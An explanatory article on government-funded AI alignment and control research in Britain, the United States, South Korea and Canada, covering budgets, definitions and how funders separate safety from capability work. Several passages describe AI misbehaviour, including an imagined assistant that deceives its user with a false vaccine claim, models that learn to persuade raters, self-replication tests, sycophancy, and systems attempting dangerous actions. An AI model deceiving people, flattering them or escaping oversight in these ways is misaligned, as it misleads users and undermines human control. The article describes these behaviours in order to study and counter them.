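# National research programmes for controllable and aligned AI: what they fund and how they judge success

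## What a national programme for controllable and aligned AI is

A national research programme for controllable and aligned AI is a government scheme that pays scientists to find ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and to ensure people can correct or stop those systems when they don't. It differs from regulation, which tells companies what they must do, and from most public funding of AI, which aims to make systems more capable. Britain runs two such programmes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, which looks for mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. The United States has AI Forge, a joint effort of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards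 and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards institute.

"National" applies only loosely here. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists partners including Canadian and Australian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The first grants went to projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the British science ministry to which AISI belongs. The programme is still British in that a British government body sets the research questions and oversees the choice of projects.

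### How a system can miss what its users intend

Developers of a modern AI system choose a score, such as the approval of human raters, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until the score is high. They do not write out the system's behaviour line by line. The score may fail to capture what people wanted. Even if it does capture this, the system may learn a different goal that earned the same score during training.

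If training rewards a chatbot for answers that raters approve of, a convincing wrong answer can receive as much reward as a correct one, even though the user wants a correct answer. Researchers call this goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by 29 governments, describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them more often, although the answers were no more accurate than before.

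*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the other, less obvious failure with an imagined assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" fitted the training data equally well. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. An assistant that learned the restaurant goal keeps proposing restaurants, and in the paper's imagined dialogue it persuades her to go with a false claim about vaccines.

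Training uses a score *s*(*f*, *D*), where *D* is the training data, to pick a function *f* from a very large family. Suppose two functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, both score well on *D* but behave differently on other data. Which one training picks then depends on chance and on the built-in biases of the training method. Shah and colleagues speak of *goal* misgeneralisation only when the system could still do the intended task in the new conditions but behaves as though it had a different one. They illustrate the distinction with an agent in a simulated world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped upside down. When its partner instead visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the partner and did far worse than an agent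 moving at random.

A funder has reason to distinguish the two failures because they call for different research. A misspecified goal needs a better way of stating or scoring what people want. A misgeneralised goal can arise even when the scoring is perfect, so it needs other remedies, such as more varied training. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid game. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Another, trained on episodes of 100 steps, encountered situations without monsters early and switched to collecting apples, as intended. Outside a grid game, nobody can list in advance all the conditions that might change.

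Many of the examples were designed to produce the failure, so they show that it can occur but provide little evidence of how often it does in practice. Real cases can also be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned the goal "be informative" from innocent questions, or OpenAI's raters, who had been told to put helpfulness first, may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can also occur in one system.

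### The vocabulary, and how funders use it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Both failures above are alignment failures. The definition leaves open whose intentions count when a developer, a user and the wider public want different things.

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system. Alice's assistant is misaligned, but she controls it as long as she can cancel the table or remove the assistant. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, treats controllability as an engineering problem and covers whether the system's state can be observed, how control passes from one party to another, and what resources the transfer requires. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted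 in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes a loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". There is no settled definition, though. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares existing definitions and finds no common core clear enough to use, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that the literature discusses how people might lose control without defining what it means to have it. A programme that promises "controllable AI" therefore gives people little they can check until it states who must be able to stop what, and under which conditions.

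Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended when conditions change. Adversarial robustness is its ability to do so when someone is deliberately trying to disrupt it. The restaurant-booking assistant lacks robustness even without an attacker.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify trusting a system for a stated use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in May 2026, divides this work into verification and validation, a distinction engineers have long used. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation checks whether the specification and the finished system serve the people concerned. A chatbot that reliably wins its raters' approval could pass verification but fail validation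 if its specification required only that approval. Some funders define assurance more narrowly. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, describes DARPA's CLARA programme, where "high-assurance" AI means systems that combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning, so that proofs can back their results.

"AI control" is the term that causes most confusion. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants for Alignment Project money how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them. It separately asks how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. In its narrow sense, "AI control" covers only the first question. Such work assumes that alignment may have failed and relies on monitoring, restricted permissions and the means to intervene. The Singapore contributors use "control"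 in roughly this way, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research agenda of the American programme, defines control broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This covers goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as well as secure containers for untrusted agents. DARPA therefore treats making a system follow human intent as part of control, whereas UK AISI treats keeping AI under human oversight and control as part of alignment research. A tally of national spending on "alignment" by name would include the Alignment Project and leave out AI Forge, although some of their work overlaps.

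### Why governments pay, and the case against

The standard argument for a national programme is market failure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. For example, using an AI system to make a fake intimate image harms the victim, but the product's price doesn't reflect that harm. Competition adds to the problem because a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

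A safety method that one company develops and publishes can also protect the users of every other company's systems. This benefits the public but gives any one company little reason to fund the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete but work together on aviation safety information and standards because an accident hurts them both.

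DARPA argues instead that military and intelligence users need AI that works with old equipment, meets strict certification rules and can be relied on where lives are at stake. These problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", according to DARPA, so private industry underfunds them. This argument justifies research for a specialised customer whose needs the mass market does not serve. Any benefit to Alice would be a spillover, though DARPA hopes that early results will persuade frontier companies (those building the most capable general-purpose models) to invest in the same directions.

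British ministers also argue that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. DSIT quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calling trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. This is the weakest of the arguments for public spending, because a company that would sell more if customers trusted its products already has a reason to fund the research.

The main objection to public funding is that frontier companies already have the models, staff and motive to do this research. If they would fund the same work anyway, public money only changes who pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep systems in-house that are more capable than any they release, and outside researchers often cannot repeat or extend the companies' experiments. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to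 independent AI alignment research fund* reported that when OpenAI gave this money to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it described frontier developers as uniquely placed for research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models. Companies have also begun to fund outside researchers directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

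OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million, argued that outside teams can follow ideas that do not fit one company's plans. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, similarly called for independent teams to test different assumptions. The argument is sound for some kinds of work, although a company on good terms with a government might be expected to make it, and OpenAI's contribution is small compared with the cost of one leading model. A mathematician studying how training settles on one solution rather than another does not need access to a company's best system, and a check on a company's safety claims is more valuable if someone outside the company carries it out.

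The objection still mostly holds for experiments on the inner workings of frontier models, where an outsider depends on the developer's cooperation. Funders acknowledge this in how they design their programmes. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits alongside the Alignment Project's grants. Credits alone let a team run larger experiments, but only on models it can already access. DARPA says it also offers university researchers access to frontier-scale models, in addition to computing power.

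### Four ways of spending the money

In an open grant scheme such as the Alignment Project, the funder publishes questions and researchers propose their own answers. The Alignment Project's agenda ranges from theory to experiment, and it welcomes projects outside the listed problems if they bear on its two main questions. Recipients of the first 60 awards included a team of economists studying how rules and incentives might restrain AI systems, and a Stanford group working on more predictable training. This breadth suits a field in which nobody knows which approach will work, but it leaves the funder with results that may never combine into a usable system.

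A mission programme starts from a bet on a technical approach. An agency appoints a programme director, who chooses a goal and assembles teams to reach it. Safeguarded AI is one such programme. Its teams, listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*, reflect its direction by including specialists in formal verification (proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification) and category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together). The parts of a mission programme support one another if the bet is right, but they may all lose their purpose at once if it is wrong. DARPA's CLARA is another mission programme, while AI Forge combines this approach with a broad invitation to universities and plans to revise its list of challenges every six months.

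Governments can also employ researchers directly. AISI has a chief scientist and a research staff, and it has tested how well two commercial models performed the steps a system would need to copy itself onto new machines. Both did well at tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were more uneven. A government laboratory gives ministers staff who can judge what companies tell them. These staff can also support the other instruments, as AISI scientists do by advising the Alignment Project's grant-holders.

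The remaining instrument is the general science call, through which governments fund a good deal of relevant work. It is easy to overlook because it has no AI safety label. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project under the US defence department's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which funds basic research by large university teams. The researchers want to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning, and one of them hopes for systems that are "more reliable, efficient and transparent". Reliability and transparency are safety aims, while efficiency is an aim of AI development in general. Whether to count such a project in a national safety budget is a matter of judgement, so estimates of that budget will differ.

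### From money to lower risk

Suppose a government wants assistants like Alice's to ask before they act when circumstances have changed. It first has to commit money. A funder then sets an agenda of research questions, and reviewers choose projects. One team might develop a training method that makes an assistant consider several possible goals and ask the user to decide when they conflict. A company then has to use the method in the assistant it sells, a step known as uptake. The risk falls only if assistants in daily use then make fewer mistakes of this kind.

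A funder's statement of this chain is called its theory of change, and AISI asked shortlisted applicants to sharpen theirs before submitting full proposals. Each step can fail separately. The agenda may drift towards making systems more capable. The method may work but interrupt users so often that no company wants it. A company may have been about to invent the method anyway, in which case the public money has little additionality, meaning the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the funding. Even good research may go unused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives for developers to use them.

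## Which governments fund this research, and how much

The British programmes have the largest published budgets in the table below. The United States has capped the price of individual AI Forge projects, but no total for the programme is known. South Korea planned to spend 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) on AI in 2026, more than ten times the sum of all known amounts in the table, but no official figure is known for how much of this goes to safety.

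| Country | Programme | Funding body | Years | Amount | Instrument | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Alignment Project | AI Security Institute, with public, charitable and company partners | From July 2025 | Over £15m at launch; over £27m by February 2026 | Grants of up to £1m in the first call, plus computing credits | AI systems that are safe, secure and under control |
| Britain | Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Four years, announced in 2024 | £59m | Mission programme with several funding calls | A "gatekeeper" AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits |
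| Britain | AI Security Institute | Central government | 2025 spending review and 2026 Budget | £240m, then another £120m | Government body with its own researchers | Solutions to pressing problems in AI safety and security |
| Britain | Challenge Fund | AI Security Institute | From March 2025 | £5m | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | Answers to open questions in AI safety and security |
| United States | AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, with CAISI | From 2026 | No total found; up to $1.5m a project in the first round | University projects lasting 12 months | AI that is more reliable, predictable, understandable and secure |
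| United States | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | 2023 | $10.9m | Grants to 11 projects | Safe and resilient systems that learn from data |
| South Korea | Real-World Active Agentic AI Technology | Ministry of Science and ICT, and its funding agency IITP | 2026 to the end of 2027 | 18bn won | Research by groups of companies and institutes | AI agents that need human intervention 10% of the time or less |
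| Canada | Contribution to the Alignment Project | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | From 2025 | Up to $1m | Share of a joint fund | Canadian research on alignment |

Japan, China, Singapore and the European Union are missing from the table, and nothing about their spending follows from that.

The programmes' aims differ more than their wording suggests. Given DARPA's broad definition of control, AI Forge comes closest to promising AI that is trustworthy, controllable and aligned with human intent. The Korean programme aims to build agents that work with little human help, and treats "safety and alignment" as one of several technical obstacles.

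### Britain

Most of the British money goes to the AI Security Institute itself. The government gave it £240 million in the June 2025 spending review, according to a law firm's summary, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the increase came amid growing concern about AI and hacking, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

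Osborne Clarke does not say what period the £240 million covers. If it is the same four years as the rest of the AI money in the review, that is £60 million a year for the institute. The money pays for testing companies' models as well as for research, and the total does not show how much goes to each.

The Alignment Project is much smaller. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government, and each project could receive up to £1 million (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, with OpenAI giving £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. DSIT announced the first 60 grants at the same time and planned a second round for the summer. If the whole £27 million had gone to those 60 projects, the average grant would have been £450,000. The real average may well be lower, because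 DSIT did not say how much it was keeping for the second round.

In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA committed a larger sum, £59 million over four years (nearly £15 million a year), to a single idea. Researchers would use advanced AI to help build a gatekeeper, a system that combines a scientific model of some part of the world with mathematical proofs. If another AI agent were balancing an electricity grid, the gatekeeper would keep the agent within limits people had agreed.

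ARIA also expected an economic return, noting that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. A safety budget can therefore include money that the funder hopes to earn back through better performance. ARIA has since cancelled part of its planned funding, so £59 million is not a reliable estimate of the programme's final cost.

The £59 million was still a substantial commitment for an agency of ARIA's size. It is about 7% of the agency's first five-year budget, which Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) gives as £800 million. The government has promised ARIA at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030.

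The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs smaller grant schemes. The UK government launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million. The fund pays between £50,000 and £200,000 a project, according to AISI's *Grants*, so it could support 25 projects at the maximum grant. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how AI could disrupt financial markets, healthcare or energy grids. Both schemes cover more than alignment. A Challenge Fund project might, for example, study how criminals misuse an AI system that does exactly what its user asks.

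### The United States

AI Forge originated in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability (finding out why an AI system behaves as it does), AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA then settled the list of research problems at a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

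GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, has the most detail on funding. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million for 12 months, including salaries and overheads. Applicants had to estimate their computing needs separately, and the programme set no fixed limit on these, so a project that needs a lot of time on a frontier model could cost the government well over $1.5 million.

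The size of AI Forge will depend on how many awards DARPA makes. DARPA plans a new round about every six months, so ten awards at the cap in each round would cost $30 million a year, excluding computing. Matching the Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $36 million) would take 24 awards at the cap. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results.

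It is also unclear how much each agency pays. GovSignals names thirteen government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. Its *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* reports that the second round adds assurance as a fourth area. It also lists CAISI under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an older NSF programme, was a modest, ordinary grant scheme that gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. NSF ran it with two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Only two of the projects are explicitly about generative AI, the kind of system behind chatbots. One, at Harvard, is on assurances that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is developing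 ways to assess AI programs that produce text or other sequences. Most of the rest deal with robots, self-driving cars, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Those projects are still relevant to controllability. A Princeton team, for instance, is building a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when its actions become unsafe. It is unclear whether this would help with a chatbot, and a funder who wants results for frontier models would not treat such projects as equivalent to work on those models.

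### South Korea

South Korea has published a lot about its AI spending but very little about how much of it goes to safety. The Ministry of Science and ICT put the 2026 AI budget at 9.9 trillion won, nearly three times the previous year's, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The money covers 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies, according to 김's overview of government support for AI, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (2026). The science ministry gets about half, 5.1 trillion won, and a single programme for computing resources gets 2.1 trillion.

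An unofficial estimate puts South Korea's safety share at about 120 billion won, or 1.2% of the total. It should carry little weight, because searches in Korean found no ministry figure to check it against. No budget for the AI Safety Institute turned up either, although *인공지능안전연구소*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, confirms that the AI Basic Act provides for the institute.

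The way the government organises its plans makes safety spending harder to trace. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI strategy committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, has twelve strategy areas, including computing infrastructure, talent, industry, culture and defence, but none has safety in its title. In 김's list of the government's national tasks, AI ethics, safety and trust come under a broader heading about citizens' safety and quality of life. Calculating a total would mean going through the projects one at a time.

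The agent programme in the table shows why that would be slow. Money Today's *Under 10% Human Intervention* describes four projects involving 26 companies and research bodies. One is building an agent that takes breast ultrasound images, analyses them and writes the report, and another is building a digital colleague that learns office work from emails and calendars. The 18 billion won, about $12 million, pays for planning, memory and cooperation between agents as well as for safety and alignment, and the ministry has not published a split. Counting all of it as safety money would be wrong because the programme's main purpose is to make AI more capable, but leaving it out would miss some alignment work done by the teams building the agents.

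The ministry also funds technology to counter the harmful use of AI, and invited proposals in February 2026 through 과학기술정보통신부's *2026년 AI 역기능 대응 기술 실증‧확산사업 공고* (2026). This is useful security work, but a tool that detects fake videos, for example, does not make the AI system that produced them easier to control.

Korean critics have objected more generally that the AI budget plan lacked detail and coordination between ministries, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*. The government has nevertheless continued to expand the budget. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* gives the science ministry's planned AI budget for 2027 as about 9.4 trillion won, 57% of the government's total, which implies a total of around 16.5 trillion. The new items it describes include 250 billion won for a public AI service and 70 billion won to help small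 businesses respond to AI threats, but none it describes is for alignment or control.

### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia both support the British fund. The Canadian AI Safety Institute promised up to $1 million, presumably Canadian dollars, for Canadian research within the Alignment Project. A smaller country can take part cheaply this way, because the British institute does most of the question-setting and finding of reviewers. Davidson stresses that the Canadian institute's research programme also works independently, so its contribution to the British fund is only part of what Canada spends. Australia's contribution comes from the AI Safety Institute in its industry department, and DSIT did not publish the amount.

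### Safety's share of AI budgets

The share of Britain's government AI funding that goes to safety varies by a factor of about ten, depending on what counts as safety.

The 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. The AI Security Institute's £240 million equals 12% of that, or about 11% of the combined total if the institute's money is additional to the £2 billion. Osborne Clarke lists about £1 billion for computing, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and the institute's £240 million. These add up to almost £2.5 billion, so some must overlap or fall outside the £2 billion. The Alignment Project's £27 million, which includes OpenAI's gift, equals only 1.4% of £2 billion.

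Spending on this research could also be measured as a share of the AI budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, UKRI will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI between 2026 and 2030. Part of that pays for work UKRI does for DSIT, so adding it to the £2 billion could count some money twice.

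In the October 2026 Budget, the share of AI money that goes to safety depends even more on what counts as safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a breakdown by the trade association techUK, describes an AI package of over £700 million, including more than £415 million for AI security. Safety's share is about 59% if all the security money counts, and about 17% if only the AI Security Institute's £120 million does. The rest of the security money goes to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a national cyber defence scheme (£60 million) and a centre for finding software weaknesses (£70 million).

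Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit is more relevant to controllability than the cyber and biosecurity schemes are. But it is mainly an emergency service, whereas a research programme would aim to make such incidents rarer.

The nearest comparison for the United States is weak. Rutgers's (2025) survey of federal AI funding lists NSF's AI budget request for 2025 as $729.16 million. The $10.9 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would be 1.5% of that, but NSF made those awards in 2023, the $10.9 million includes private money, and the $729.16 million was only a request. The safety total should also include NSF's share of AI Forge, but no figure for it was found.

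South Korea's unofficial 1.2% is close to the figures for the Alignment Project and NSF, but these shares are hard to compare. The Korean total includes chips, factories and start-up funds, whereas NSF's request covers an agency that mostly pays for research. A country that buys many graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, will have a low safety share even if its safety programme is excellent. One Korean purchase of 13,000 processors cost 1.46 trillion won according to the OECD, about twelve times the unofficial safety figure for 2026. The absolute sum and the number of researchers it supports are probably more useful than a percentage for judging whether a safety programme is large enough.

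### Public money beside philanthropic and company money

Charitable funders were paying for this research before most governments took an interest, and public programmes have now caught up with at least one of them. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is also its main funder. The Alignment Project's first £15 million was worth about $20 million, but it supports projects over a longer period, so it is not directly comparable with one year's grants. Safeguarded AI is easier to compare because ARIA gave the period its budget covers. Its planned spending of nearly £15 million a year, also about $20 million, is more than 50% above Open Philanthropy's figure.

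Governments and charities often pay into the same fund. Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and other private backers support the Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF programme. Separate totals for government programmes and charitable grants could therefore both include the same money.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is a large gift for this field, about a fifth of the Alignment Project and more than the whole Challenge Fund. But it can't be used to estimate what OpenAI spends on its own safety staff, and the same is true of gifts from the other companies that back the fund. Comparing public grants with company gifts would therefore understate the companies' part in the research, perhaps by a lot.

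### Why the totals mislead

A funder may announce money years before a researcher receives any. When ARIA announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, its first open call was worth £3.5 million, about 6% of the total. Promised sums can also shrink, as the later cancellation shows. In the United States, an announced figure may be only a budget request, which still has to get through Congress. Rutgers notes that the 2024 spending law set no specific level for AI at NSF. The most reliable figure would be the money paid to research teams by a given date, but none of the programmes in the table uses it as its headline figure.

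Computing credits are hard to compare with cash grants. A credit lets a team use a company's machines or models up to a stated value, usually at the company's own prices. The company may pay far less to supply the service, and a team cannot use credits to hire a researcher. Davidson lists £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits in addition to the Alignment Project's £15 million. Transformer described a £15 million effort that provides grants, computing and venture capital, which could lead readers to think the £15 million included the credits.

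The difference matters more as the credits grow. Britain's biosecurity initiative has £165 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If these were reported as a single £365 million figure, more than half of it would be services from two companies. AI Forge, by contrast, excludes computing from its $1.5 million project cap, so its figures understate the projects' cost.

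Company gifts also make government spending look larger than it is. Without OpenAI's money, the Alignment Project has a little over £21 million, and not all of that is taxpayers' money, because Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also support the project. DSIT has not said how much each gave. Two of the backers, UKRI and ARIA, are British public bodies with their own AI budgets. If their contributions come out of those budgets, adding the Alignment Project to UKRI's £1.6 billion or ARIA's £1 billion counts some money twice.

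Labels also make this funding hard to measure. British ministers use "AI security" for defences against hackers and biological threats as well as for research on AI systems that might escape human control. A single grant can also mix aims. The UCLA and Illinois team in the NSF programme hopes to use the same algorithms to prevent bias and discrimination, align AI with human values and reduce unexpected failures. Fairness research may overlap with alignment, since a system that treats people unfairly is often doing something its developers did not intend. But a fairness project may not help anyone stop a system that is out of control, and nobody can divide such a grant exactly between its aims.

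AI Forge raises the same difficulty for a whole programme. Its research areas would fit easily into a safety budget, but NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said in the agency's announcement that the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. A generous count of safety funding would include the programme's entire budget, though a stricter one might exclude it because of that aim.

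## How safety agendas are separated from capability goals

Suppose a developer finds a way to make an AI assistant notice when its user has changed her mind. The assistant is better aligned because it does what she wants, and it is also a better product that more people will pay for. A government grant for the method would fund both safety research and product development.

Greater capability also changes how safe a system is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, point out that a more capable system causes fewer accidents, but a malicious user can do more harm with it. Safety and capability are easier to tell apart in ordinary software, where few people would mistake a faster program for a more secure one. Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim for differential progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a system's safety more than its other properties.

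Funders use four rules to keep a safety agenda from becoming a capability agenda. Two of them, topic lists and entry conditions, depend on what the research is about, while the other two, the commercial gap and additionality, depend on who else would do the work.

### Topic lists

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a list of research topics from a meeting in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government AI safety institutes. The list covers only technical research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out policy research. Its three areas are assessing a system's risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release.

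A programme officer can compare a proposal with a list like this in minutes, and researchers from rival countries can agree on topics without agreeing on why each one matters. But a heading reveals little about a particular project. "Designing a system that meets its specification" could describe a way to stop an assistant leaking passwords or, if the specification calls for it, a way to make the assistant write more persuasive advertisements. The word "merely" also allows work that makes systems both more trustworthy and more powerful.

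*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* openly accepts this overlap for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back their use, so the paper calls progress on both "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". It also adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. This area is probably the easiest to separate from capability research. For example, one of its topics is screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which does not improve chatbots.

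Both editions also describe "areas of mutual interest", where a safety advance gives its owner so little competitive edge that sharing it does the owner almost no harm. Agreed risk thresholds are one example. This idea could serve as a more precise test, since a method that made models much more capable would fail it because a company would lose by giving the method to a rival. However, both editions use the idea to find subjects for international cooperation, not to decide what belongs on the list.

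### Entry conditions

A funder can set conditions that every proposal has to meet. NSF was unusually explicit about what it would not fund in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It planned to spend $20 million over two years and awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first year.

The programme turned away projects that applied existing machine learning without addressing safety concerns such as robustness or rare extreme events. It also rejected proposals that increased safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures. For example, it would have rejected a proposal to reduce self-driving car crashes simply by making image recognition more accurate.

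In 2023, NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, though that exclusion has little to do with capability. AI Forge, a 2026 programme that NSF helps to run, made adversarial robustness one of its three original areas, so the scope of "safety" research can change considerably even within one agency.

Applicants also had to supply evidence. Each proposal had to:

- describe the parts of the system that learn from data, and justify using them;
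- state in plain English what safety means for the whole system, precisely enough to test or prove;
- explain why that property is critical;
- name the assumptions about the environment under which it holds;
- offer techniques for establishing how far the system has the property;
- validate those techniques through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with actual learning systems.

NSF returned proposals for projects costing more than $800,000 without review if they lacked an experiment on an actual learning system. It would consider the programme successful if future developers could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments and support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

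These requirements probably do more than the exclusions to keep out relabelled capability work, because a team has to name a safety property and show how it will test for it. Some projects are still hard to classify. One that NSF chose, at the University of Virginia, looks for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent those failures from recurring. A car company might well pay for this work, but it fits NSF's conditions because it improves how the software handles rare, dangerous situations rather than its average driving.

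Whether a proposal counts as safety work then depends on how reviewers interpret the word "primarily", and applicants know this. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. One of the three causes they list is grant applications, where researchers may describe their work in terms of safety because a funder wants to hear it. The other two are company public relations and the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

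### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. They took 26 chat models and 12 standard capability tests, which ranged from school mathematics to medical exam questions. They arranged the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. With those weights written as a vector *PC*₁, the capability score of model *i* is

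(*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

or, in words, the weighted sum of the model's rescaled test results. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, the team ranked the models by capability score and by safety result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. As a reference point for a high correlation, capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows selected results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

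| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting machine-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
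| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with model capability, so a developer could raise them by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. But more capable models were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

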